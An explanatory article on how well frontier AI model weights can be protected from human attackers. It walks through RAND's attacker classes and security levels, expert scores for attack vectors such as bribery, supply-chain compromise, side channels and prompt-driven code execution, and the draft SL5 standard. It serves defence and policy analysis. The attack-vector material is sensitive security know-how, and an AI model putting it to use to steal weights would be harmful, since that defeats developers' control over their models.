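# How well can AI model weights be protected against determined human attackers?

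## What are model weights, and what does a claim to protect them say?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a fairly short program that lays out a calculation and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that the calculation uses. The weights start out close to random, and training adjusts them over weeks or months on thousands of processors until the calculation produces useful text or code. Almost everything the model can do depends on them. Developers keep the weights in ordinary computer files, so anyone who can read those files can usually copy them.

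Companies, governments and security researchers therefore argue about how well anyone can protect these files from human thieves, who range from lone hobbyists to the intelligence services of the largest states. Much of the vocabulary they use comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024).

### What a thief gains

RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computing hardware and the model's architecture, which is the plan of the calculation that uses the weights. Needing the architecture is a weak barrier, because many employees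 have to know it, an engineer can memorize it and take it out of the building, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights themselves.

Open-weight models, whose makers let anyone download the files, give an idea of the hardware needed to run a large model. One of the largest is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters (for present purposes, weights). According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running such models, Kimi K3 barely fits in a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors and needs at least sixteen of the smaller B200s. vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, recommends several machines for production traffic, which a thief who wants the model for a small team would not have.

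A stolen closed model would take somewhat more work to run. vLLM's developers had to write new code for the unusual parts of Kimi K3's design, and they had access to that design. Thieves of an unpublished model would have to write such code themselves or steal it too. This would probably do little more than delay a competent team.

A thief who has the weights escapes the developer's control. Customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can log them, refuse them or close the account. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that running weights on local machines makes use and misuse harder to monitor. The thief can also train the model further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on research secrets (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026),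 compares stolen weights with stolen training methods. A method is of little use to a group that lacks the computers, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability".

### How large the files are, and where they sit

A weight file's size is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill about 5.6 terabytes. Its makers release most of it at 4 bits, which shrinks the file to roughly 1.4 terabytes, plus a little for the parts kept at higher precision. The smaller version of a model can have nearly the same abilities as the larger one, so a thief would presumably steal the smaller file.

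Developers of closed models seldom publish their sizes. Elon Musk said the model underlying Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, according to the Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. For most other closed models, there are only estimates. Alan D. Thompson, who compiles data on model sizes, describes a method that Bojie Li of the company Pine AI published in April 2026. It estimates a model's size by testing how many facts the model can recall and comparing its score with those of 89 open models of known size. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, or 1.6 to 14 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Dean (2025) uses a figure of roughly 2 terabytes in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, which would fit on a portable drive. But a transfer of terabytes over a network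 is easier to notice or block than a leaked idea, and RAND considers the size of the files an advantage for the defender.

Where the weights are kept matters as much. RAND considers five settings: the training run itself, research on the trained model, use by the company's own staff, service to the public, and installation at another organisation that runs the model on its own machines. Public service is hard to secure because customers expect an answer at any hour, so the developer cannot keep the weights offline. Copies also spread, and one badly guarded copy is enough for an attacker to steal the weights, however well the others are protected. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some weights still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects developers to confine them increasingly to data centres.

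### Five classes of operation and five levels of defence

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | SL1 "can likely thwart" these attempts |
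| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2 "can likely thwart most" of them |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, authorised access | SL3 "can likely thwart" them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | SL4 "can likely thwart most" of them |
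| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State powers, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them |

The classes describe operations, and one attacker can mount operations of several classes. A skilled criminal group that launches automated attacks across the internet is running an OC2 operation at most, but if the same group spends months on a single company, that is an OC3 operation. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. A company's claim to be safe from a particular state is therefore incomplete unless the company also says how much effort it expects that state to make.

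The budgets cover the specific operation and exclude what the attacker has already built. An intelligence service that keeps a stock of undisclosed software flaws can use one at little extra cost, even if finding it took years, so it can do much more with $10 million than a newcomer can.

OC3 includes both a well-equipped criminal gang and a disgruntled senior researcher who has almost no money and no hacking experience but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the specific measures only partly overlap. A company that can stop the gang but can't stop the researcher from stealing its weights has not reached SL3.

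A system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers its level describes. The definitions don't put a number on "likely", and those for SL2 and SL4 cover only "most" operations of the class, so some may succeed even when the system performs as intended. A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" the operations in its class, which means an informed person can make a respectable case that it would, though other informed people may think that case mistaken. A claim to have reached SL5 therefore implies less certainty than a claim to have reached SL4, though against a far stronger opponent.

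The levels have a second ambiguity. RAND defines each level by the kind of attack it would probably defeat, but also gives each a benchmark, a list of minimum measures based on expert interviews. The SL2 benchmark, for example, keeps weights on servers and off personal devices, and the SL3 benchmark adds a programme against insider threats and confines authorised staff to software interfaces that make copying harder. A company that says "We are at SL3" may mean that it has put the listed measures in place, or that it would probably defeat an OC3 operation. The first claim is much easier to check, but it does not establish the second, and RAND does not offer the benchmarks as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

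### What a complete claim contains

"Our weights are secure" is hard to assess because it leaves nearly everything open. A claim that somebody could check, or at least argue about productively, names five things: the asset, the attacker, the period, the probability of holding out, and the defences that the claimant assumes to be in place. An imaginary company might rewrite its sentence like this:

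> "If a single OC3 operation tries during 2027 to copy the full weights of our newest model from anywhere we keep them, we have at least a 95% chance of preventing the theft that year. This assumes that the weights exist only in our two data centres, that no employee can read the files directly, and that two people must approve any exception."

In the longer version, "any place where we keep them" covers the backup, the research copy and the compressed 4-bit version. It does not cover distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the old one's answers without touching the files. Because the attacker is OC3, the company must have considered its own staff as well as outside criminals. A sceptic would probably challenge the assumptions at the end first. If an engineer moves a copy to a laptop in March, the 95% figure no longer applies and the company has to stop quoting it.

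RAND's levels specify the asset and the attacker, and the benchmarks outline the defences. The levels give the probability only as "likely" and set no period over which the defence must hold; the weeks and years in the table measure how long the attackers work. Dean adds both numbers in the Weights Security Levels (WSL), which require a 95% chance of resisting an operation that tries to steal the weights in under two months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use WSL for RAND's original levels, where neither number applies.

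### One operation and many

A 95% chance of holding out sounds comfortable, and for one operation it may be. Developers of valuable models should expect more than one. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, and *n* operations are independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5% and ten operations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With a hundred operations, it is above 99%. To keep the overall risk from ten operations down to 5%, the company would have to limit each operation's chance of success to about 0.5%. Risk also accumulates over time. If a new, independent operation began every two months and the company had a 95% chance of stopping each one, it would have about a 26% chance of losing the weights within a year.

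The 40% figure assumes that the ten operations are independent, which is a strong assumption. If they all depend on the same flaw in the same product, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the total risk stays close to 5%. The total cannot exceed 50%, the sum of the ten separate chances, so 40% is towards the upper end of the range. The odds also change during real campaigns, since a failed attempt may teach the attacker how the network is laid out, or may alert the defender and get the hole closed. The calculation is not a forecast for any actual company, but it shows why the risk from one operation cannot be used as the risk from every attacker over several years. RAND similarly warns that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher where many attempts are likely.

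### Whether the vault is bought, and whether it holds

A forecast that model weights will be safe by 2028 needs both an investment assumption and a capability estimate. An investment assumption is a premise about how much protection a company or government will choose to build, and by when. A capability estimate is a judgement or measurement of what an attacker can do against a given defence. An excellent judge of attackers' capabilities may know nothing about how much a company will invest in security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately address only capability. Their framework describes what security an organisation would probably need to protect something against a given class of adversary, and leaves open whether the organisation should or will pay for it. A forecast can fail because nobody built the defences or because attackers got through them, and evidence about attackers'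 capabilities can correct only the second kind of mistake.

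## How do security experts judge which attackers could succeed?

No public record shows how often criminal gangs or intelligence services try to steal secrets from technology companies, or how often they succeed, so estimates of their capability have to come from people who have attacked or defended such companies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that also defined the five attacker classes, collected such estimates for 38 methods of attack. Its scores summarise opinion, so their reliability depends on whom RAND asked and how.

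### Whom RAND asked, and about what

RAND lists 32 interviews when describing its method, though its conclusion mentions 31. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), eight of them as senior security staff. Another four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government officials who specialise in information security, six prominent people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. More than half the panel had therefore worked at the companies that hold the weights. That experience helps in judging how these companies work, but probably helps less in judging what a leading intelligence service can do.

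From the interviews and published sources, RAND compiled a list of "attack vectors", which are distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They range from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. A vector could get onto the list in three ways:

- RAND found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely to work, which was the case for several methods specific to AI.
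- Several experts testified that attackers had used it, although no public evidence existed. This applied to a few advanced methods of states.

RAND says that attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods it lists. For example, the breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. Readers can look up cases like this, but for the few methods that rest on experts' testimony, they have to trust the experts and RAND's choice of them.

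The number 38 depends on how finely one divides the methods. RAND's 2023 interim version had about 40, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

### What a score from 1 to 5 means

RAND scored every vector for each of the five attacker classes, for a total of 190 scores. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The table has one example from each of RAND's nine categories.

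| Category and number of vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and exploiting a single zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not fixed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering, or tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Exploiting flaws in that system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
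| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific methods (5) | Using a prompt to make the system run the attacker's code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
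| Supply chain attacks (3) | Compromising services or equipment that the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Each percentage describes a single operation. RAND assumes that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available protections, roughly SL1, plus the relevant defence if the vector consists of beating a particular one. An operation succeeds if it directly helps towards stealing the weights, even if several more steps remain. Exploiting a flaw to run code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions therefore doesn't count, though exploiting the same flaw to get closer to the weights does.

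The score of 4 for bribery in the OC3 column means that a single operation has a 60–80% chance of getting useful help from someone inside an average company, not a 60–80% chance of stealing the weights. An attacker usually has to complete several steps, which is less likely than completing any one of them. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of an attacker trying to reach a database server, with an 80% chance of completing the first step and a 90% chance of completing the second. Multiplying these gives a 72% chance of completing both, and the attacker must still complete a third. However, an attacker who can choose among many routes has a better chance than any single route suggests. RAND's table includes neither calculation, and nobody can get a probability of theft by adding or multiplying its scores.

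The scores also reflect the attacker's willingness to act. RAND asked the experts whether the weakness would exist, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks. An armed break-in scores only 2 for OC4. A leading state could presumably find enough armed people, so the low score may reflect reluctance more than inability. The score could rise if such a state wanted the weights much more, even if its skills stayed the same.

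RAND sensibly gave the experts these definitions so that they would all answer the same question. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of Draft Trees*, which describes tests of a scheme for ranking software flaws, reports that analysts who disagreed about a result had often understood the scenario differently. RAND's definitions still leave at least one ambiguity. The note under its table describes an arbitrary attacker from each class, but according to the accompanying explanation, the scores represent the class member most capable of the attack. These could be very different people in OC3, which includes both criminal gangs and company insiders. If the scores represent the most capable member for each attack, no actual OC3 attacker has all the abilities in the OC3 column.

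### Why the scores are not averages

The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then showed them tentative scores, asked what they would change, and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave a range or a verbal opinion instead of a number.

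RAND so had no complete set of numbers to average. It calls each score a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, which means the researchers considered the numbers, ranges and remarks they had and chose a value near the middle. They also discarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not use a method that several attackers in that class had already used.

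This is a reasonable way to use everything the experts offered, but it hides how much they agreed. A score of 3 might mean that everyone thought the chance was about even, or that half the experts thought the attack nearly hopeless and the other half thought it nearly certain to work. RAND's table gives a single number in each cell, with no range and no count of the experts behind it.

### The methods that only states can use

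The number of attack vectors scored above 1 is a rough measure of an attacker's options. It is 10 of 38 for OC1 attackers, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is from OC2 to OC3, the first level that includes insiders and well-organised criminals.

RAND says that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. Nine rows of its table fit that description:

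| Vector | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors placed deliberately in the algorithms, protocols or products that control access | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction, or working out the weights from the model's responses | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from by-products such as electromagnetic emissions | 2 | 3 |
| Evasion of physical access controls | 3 | 5 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 2 | 3 |
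| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate placement, or getting an agent hired | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage, or pressure on the company as a whole | 3 | 5 |

The vector RAND left out is probably military takeover, since it is the only one that still scores 1 for OC4. The report's summary gives yet another figure for the vectors that are infeasible for nonstate attackers, "about a dozen". The difference matters little in practice, but it is a reason not to treat such counts as exact.

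Six of the nine depend on people or physical access, so better hacking skills alone would not make them feasible for a criminal gang. "Infeasible" is a strong word for a score of 1, which covers any chance of success from zero to almost 20%. An amateur hacker attempting a military takeover and a competent gang with a 15% chance of getting its own candidate hired would both score 1.

### How scores become defences

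RAND used the scores to decide which protections belong at each security level. It introduces protection against an attack vector at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. For example, bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, and RAND first lists an insider-threat programme at SL3. Side-channel attacks score 1 for OC3 and 2 for OC4, so protection against them begins at SL4.

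Under this rule, moving a score from 1 to 2 can bring a measure in one level earlier, while moving it from 4 to 5 changes nothing because the measure is already on the list. Since Nevo and colleagues rounded their scores, a small shift of opinion near the boundary between 1 and 2 can decide whether a company aiming at SL3 gets advice about a particular attack.

The threshold is also hard to reconcile with any claim of 95% protection. An attack with an 18% chance of working for OC3 scores 1, so the rule adds no specific measure against it to SL3. Other measures may stop it anyway, and one successful step is not a complete theft. But a company could implement every measure on the list and still have a gap too large for a 95% claim.

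RAND applied the rule with judgement, considering how measures work together and adding backups in case some of them fail, such as the two independent layers of security that SL3 requires. It then revised the lists over several rounds with experts. Those revisions matter a great deal because every score describes an attack on a company at about SL1, unless the method consists of beating a particular defence. The table does not show how an OC3 operation would fare against an SL3 system. Experts have to judge separately whether the listed measures are enough to stop one, using the scores as evidence but not as a test of their conclusion.

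### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts differed little on ordinary digital attacks: exploiting software flaws, stealing credentials, and breaking or bypassing access controls. They also agreed more about attackers in classes OC1 to OC3 than about those in the two strongest classes. Most accepted that insiders are a serious danger and that defending against them deserves considerable effort. They mostly agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

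Experts' answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and the more unusual ways into data and networks. RAND notes that opinions differed especially on side-channel attacks and on access to large numbers of zero-days, the latter being an exception to the general agreement about digital attacks. Academics study these kinds of attack less, or only a few attackers can attempt them, so experts have fewer public cases to learn from.

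The same pattern appeared when the experts discussed defences. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, while some wanted SL3 set slightly higher and others slightly lower. Their disagreement about SL4 and SL5 was much more basic. Views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures sufficient against all attackers, including the most capable states, to claiming that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation.

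The extra measures at SL4 and SL5 are largely a waste of money and researchers' time if the first group is right, and inadequate against OC5 if the second is. RAND's top levels are a compromise between these positions, so anyone who cites them as expert opinion on what is needed against a leading state should mention how much the experts disagreed.

Several disputes were about practicality as much as security. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Experts also hotly debated outbound bandwidth limits, which cap how much data can leave the system holding the weights. Some considered them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to that work.

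The experts overwhelmingly supported getting the modern security basics right and using confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine during use. Confidential computing was not yet ready for production in mid-2024. In general, the experts agreed more on which measures to include than on which ones protect the weights most. This makes it harder to choose among the measures if a company can't afford them all.

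### The same method applied to research secrets

In a July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the method to research secrets rather than model weights. A weight file can be kept on a guarded server, but a training method also exists in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and an employee may be able to give it away in a short conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, including risks from former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. They count the other 38 as inherited from the weights study, though the match is loose, since the new list adds seduction and drops access to zero-days at scale. The study also defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five attacker classes. Each level adds measures to those of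 the corresponding weight level. From ISL2 upwards, the main addition is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up secrets so that no single break-in or disloyal employee exposes all of them.

The panel was smaller, with ten experts at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten taking part remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. The experts gave yes-or-no style ratings of whether each attack was feasible and whether it could be mitigated, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. They then calculated "gap scores" by comparing the perceived strength of the attackers with that of the defences, and used them to find levels that were too weak or too strict. Comparing attack with defence improves on the 2024 scores, which are for attacks on a weakly defended company.

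The conversion could also give a high score to an attack that nobody thinks very likely to succeed. If all twenty experts think an attack has a 55% chance of working, and all rate it feasible, combining their ratings could give it the top score. A high score would then reflect agreement more than likelihood, so a 5 in this study may not mean the same as a 5 in the earlier one. Outsiders can't easily check how much this matters. The study refers readers to its Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation.

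One result, the rating of supply chain attacks, differs visibly from 2024. The earlier table gives attacks through a company's code a score of 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2. In the new study, attacks through software suppliers scored high for every class, including amateurs. The threat may have grown, or research secrets may be easier to reach this way than weights. The new panel and the new scale are equally plausible explanations, and the published results are not enough to tell which explanations are correct.

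The study's purpose is conditional and descriptive, so it does not assess which insights deserve secrecy or estimate the harm from a theft. It also does not rank the measures within a level.

### How far to trust the scores

The list of attack methods is the most reliable part of this work, because one documented case is enough to show that a method is possible, regardless of expert opinion. The broad ordering of attacker classes is also fairly reliable, because each class by definition has all the capacities of the classes below it. The percentages are much less reliable than either the list or the ordering.

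A panel's advice can depend a good deal on who sits on it. In the insights study, experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. Six of the 2024 panel's 32 members were government security officials, and its conclusions about the strongest attackers may depend heavily on what those six said. The intelligence experts may be right because they have seen more, or they may overrate the kind of attack they spent their careers on. Their evidence is mostly secret, so outsiders have little basis for deciding which is true.

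Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the 2024 report, is chief executive of the security firm Irregular, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the company's page about the report. This is a reason to treat the scores with some care but not to dismiss them, since people who know how to break into AI companies tend to work for security firms.

Showing experts a tentative score may also have influenced them, because people often stay close to a number they have just seen. RAND asked them to concentrate on scores they disputed, so an expert's silence about a score might have meant agreement, lack of knowledge or lack of time.

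A more serious weakness is that nobody checked whether the experts were well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Some studies test this with questions whose answers the organisers already know, then give more weight to the experts who do well. RAND describes no such step. Experts' predictions about weaker attackers could be tested, since companies regularly pay testers to break into their systems and could compare the results with the predictions. There is almost no public evidence for testing predictions about OC5 operations.

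RAND was right to discard expert opinions that known cases contradicted, but doing so probably raised some scores and lowered few. A few successful thefts can refute an expert who calls an attack impossible, but refuting one who calls it 80% likely to succeed would require data on failed attempts, which seldom become public.

The scores are also more than two years old. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific methods. It did not mark the finding of individual zero-days, which scores 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals. Anything that makes such flaws much easier to find would raise both scores, and SL1 and SL2 would then need stronger defences. Other researchers have since built on the framework, but their work does not make the 2024 scores more accurate. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, for example,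 uses the classes OC1 to OC5 to describe the attackers in its risk scenarios.

RAND thinks its assessments may underestimate the threat. Capable states probably have methods the experts have never heard of, and new ones will appear. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a study of detected attacks would miss most of them. Most of the analysis also assumes a foreign state working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights if its own government were willing to use its powers against it.

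These are good reasons, but some features of the method raise the scores. The scores assume a poorly protected victim, count partial steps as successes and, on one reading, represent the best attacker in each class. For a company with defences well above SL1, many of the scores for individual steps are probably too high. However, the scores leave out any attack method that none of the 32 experts knew about.

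## What would it take to stop a leading state's best operation?

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, the level that should thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Standard industry practice and off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from such an attacker. Engineers still had to develop many of the measures RAND listed for SL5, although RAND left out any that needed novel research. A company would probably also need help from the national security community to put them all in place.

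The SL5 list builds on those for SL3 and SL4. The table compares a few of the measures.

| Measure | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights sit | A few centrally managed locations | Separate machines with few, tightly managed connections | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices |
| Example limit on outgoing data | 1% of the weights' size a year, for researchers who run their own code on the weights | 5% of the weights' size a year over all connections, enforced in hardware | 50 GB a month from the isolated network, by any means |
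| Physical access | Locked or guarded at all times | Nobody can reach the machines alone or in a pair without further approval | Armed guards, and nobody works on the system alone |
| Security staff | At least two dozen people, or 5% of the company if that is more | About 100 people or more | Adds a dedicated team that searches for zero-days |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

RAND counts a layer as independent if it should hold even after all the others have failed. If each layer had a 50% chance of stopping an operation, two independent layers would let through 25% of operations, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. In practice, several layers may rely on the same supplier, administrator or building, and a state with years to prepare would look for such shared dependencies.

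Security measures disrupt ordinary work much more at SL4 than at lower levels. The SL4 measures no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, so every connection to the machines that hold the weights must pass through simple, specialised devices. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people have a chance to block them. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the SL4 review because it depends on so many other programs, and a company would have to secure it with great effort or write its own. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a service that has gone down.

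### The first draft of a standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is turning the SL5 goal into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first draft, version 0.1, written with help from about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, though they may not be willing to pay for it.

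Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A company that met every requirement in it would still fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and gets more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This focus makes the problem easier, because a company can disconnect a model that it doesn't offer to the public.

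### Cutting off the network

The SL5 network in the draft has no connection to any outside network. This stops attackers who work over the internet from another country, and it denies malware already inside an easy way to send data out. But it doesn't stop everyone. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage points out that Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though Iran had taken very serious steps to secure it.

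The isolation makes researchers' daily work harder, because they can't look something up or download a program on the machine they work with. All outside data is held in a separate staging area for automated screening, since it might contain material designed to corrupt or take control of a model. People review whatever the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues say the best screening available can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's material, and they leave open whether research will ever produce screening that can.

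The network may span several sites, including offices far from the data centre. Under the draft, each link between sites has at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several such devices can protect a long-distance link against a state.

Within the isolated network, the weights sit in still more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Only tested, cryptographically signed code can run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. A researcher, or a spy using the researcher's account, therefore can't run a short program that copies the weights. Staff can still send requests to the model from outside the enclave and receive its answers.

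This rule probably slows some kinds of research much more than others. Someone who only needs the model's answers would notice little. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) all need direct access to the weights, and people in these fields often change a few lines of code, check the result and repeat. If each change had to wait for tests and a signature, a step that takes minutes could take hours or days. The draft does allow for automated research by letting experiments that a model designs run on confined machines outside the enclaves without full human review.

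Each enclave also has to fit within a single facility. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, and any transfer above the enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This may make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day by courier. If that doesn't work, a company whose largest site is too small for its next model would have to choose between a smaller model and weaker security.

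### Buildings and people

The draft bases its building requirements on ICD 705, the US government's rules for rooms where people handle classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, entrances have two interlocking doors, and builders may include windows only where safety codes require them. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Cabinets that hold the weights need a further layer of shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

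These measures target methods that few attackers other than states can use, such as reading secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions. They also make it harder to plant a device or walk out with a disk. A company has to design them into a building from the start, so they appear in a draft about long lead times. Once the building exists, the main drawback is that nobody can use the network from home or hold a video call near it. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much shielding the cabinets need. They also ask whether a company's certification of its own building means much compared with government accreditation.

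The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company interviews references for people at the top two levels. It screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Critical operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian at the highest level, so a single bribed or coerced employee can't copy the weights, although two working together might be able to.

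One of the draft's access rules could slow research more than all the technical measures. Only people at the highest clearance level may enter a shielded area without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Every terminal on the SL5 network has to be inside a shielded area, so, read literally, the rules require every researcher who uses the network to have the highest clearance or a constant escort. Thiergart and colleagues may not intend this, since they describe the highest level as one for custodians of the weights. They don't estimate how much any of their measures would slow research.

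Vetting is also the area where a private company can do the least on its own. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary commercial checks cover little more than criminal records and past jobs. They miss money troubles that make someone vulnerable to blackmail, and contacts with foreign intelligence services. Government investigators can look into these, and lying to them can be a crime. Insider theft is a real risk, and the paper reports that a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

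The draft therefore leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5, or whether companies need classified contracts or new laws that let the government help. It also does not settle how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or how to monitor staff in states such as California and Illinois, whose laws restrict monitoring. Brundage thinks requiring a security clearance from everyone at the leading American companies is unworkable, because so many of their critical staff are not citizens. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules can slow research and make a company less attractive to the best people.

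### Protecting weights while a chip is using them

Encryption protects stored weights well, since a thief who steals the disk can't read them without the key. But a processor has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing is designed to protect them during the calculation. The chip first uses a secret built in by its manufacturer to prove its identity and show which software it is running. It then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read.

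This helps against an attacker who has taken over the surrounding computer, which is a common result of a successful hack. For SL4, RAND requires that the key never leave the protected area, that only audited and signed code run there, and that this code send out only the model's answers. The protected area must also resist physical attack, which confidential computing on AI chips did not do in 2024.

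Encryption on AI chips still leaves a large gap in physical security. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips encrypt data travelling between chips but keep the weights unencrypted in the memory of the accelerator, the specialised processor that runs the model. Encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. The chip controls which software may read the memory, but this may not stop someone who opens the machine and reads the memory with instruments. Thiergart and colleagues likewise note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for.

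Jain and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration, called Hermes, in which researchers reconstructed a neural network exactly by watching the unencrypted traffic between a computer's main processor and its accelerator. Confidential computing encrypts that traffic, so it would stop this attack, but it has to cover every machine involved, and a large model runs on many accelerators at once. It also adds roughly 10–20% to the time a model takes to answer, and according to Jain and colleagues, most models run without it.

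Their remedy, CloakLM, is software that scatters the weights around the accelerator's memory so that a raw copy is hard to piece together. It causes little slowdown. It is meant only to make theft more expensive, and it isn't designed to stop attackers who control the operating system or can read the records of where each piece went. It could be a useful obstacle for a criminal, but an operation with a thousand people and a billion dollars would probably get past it.

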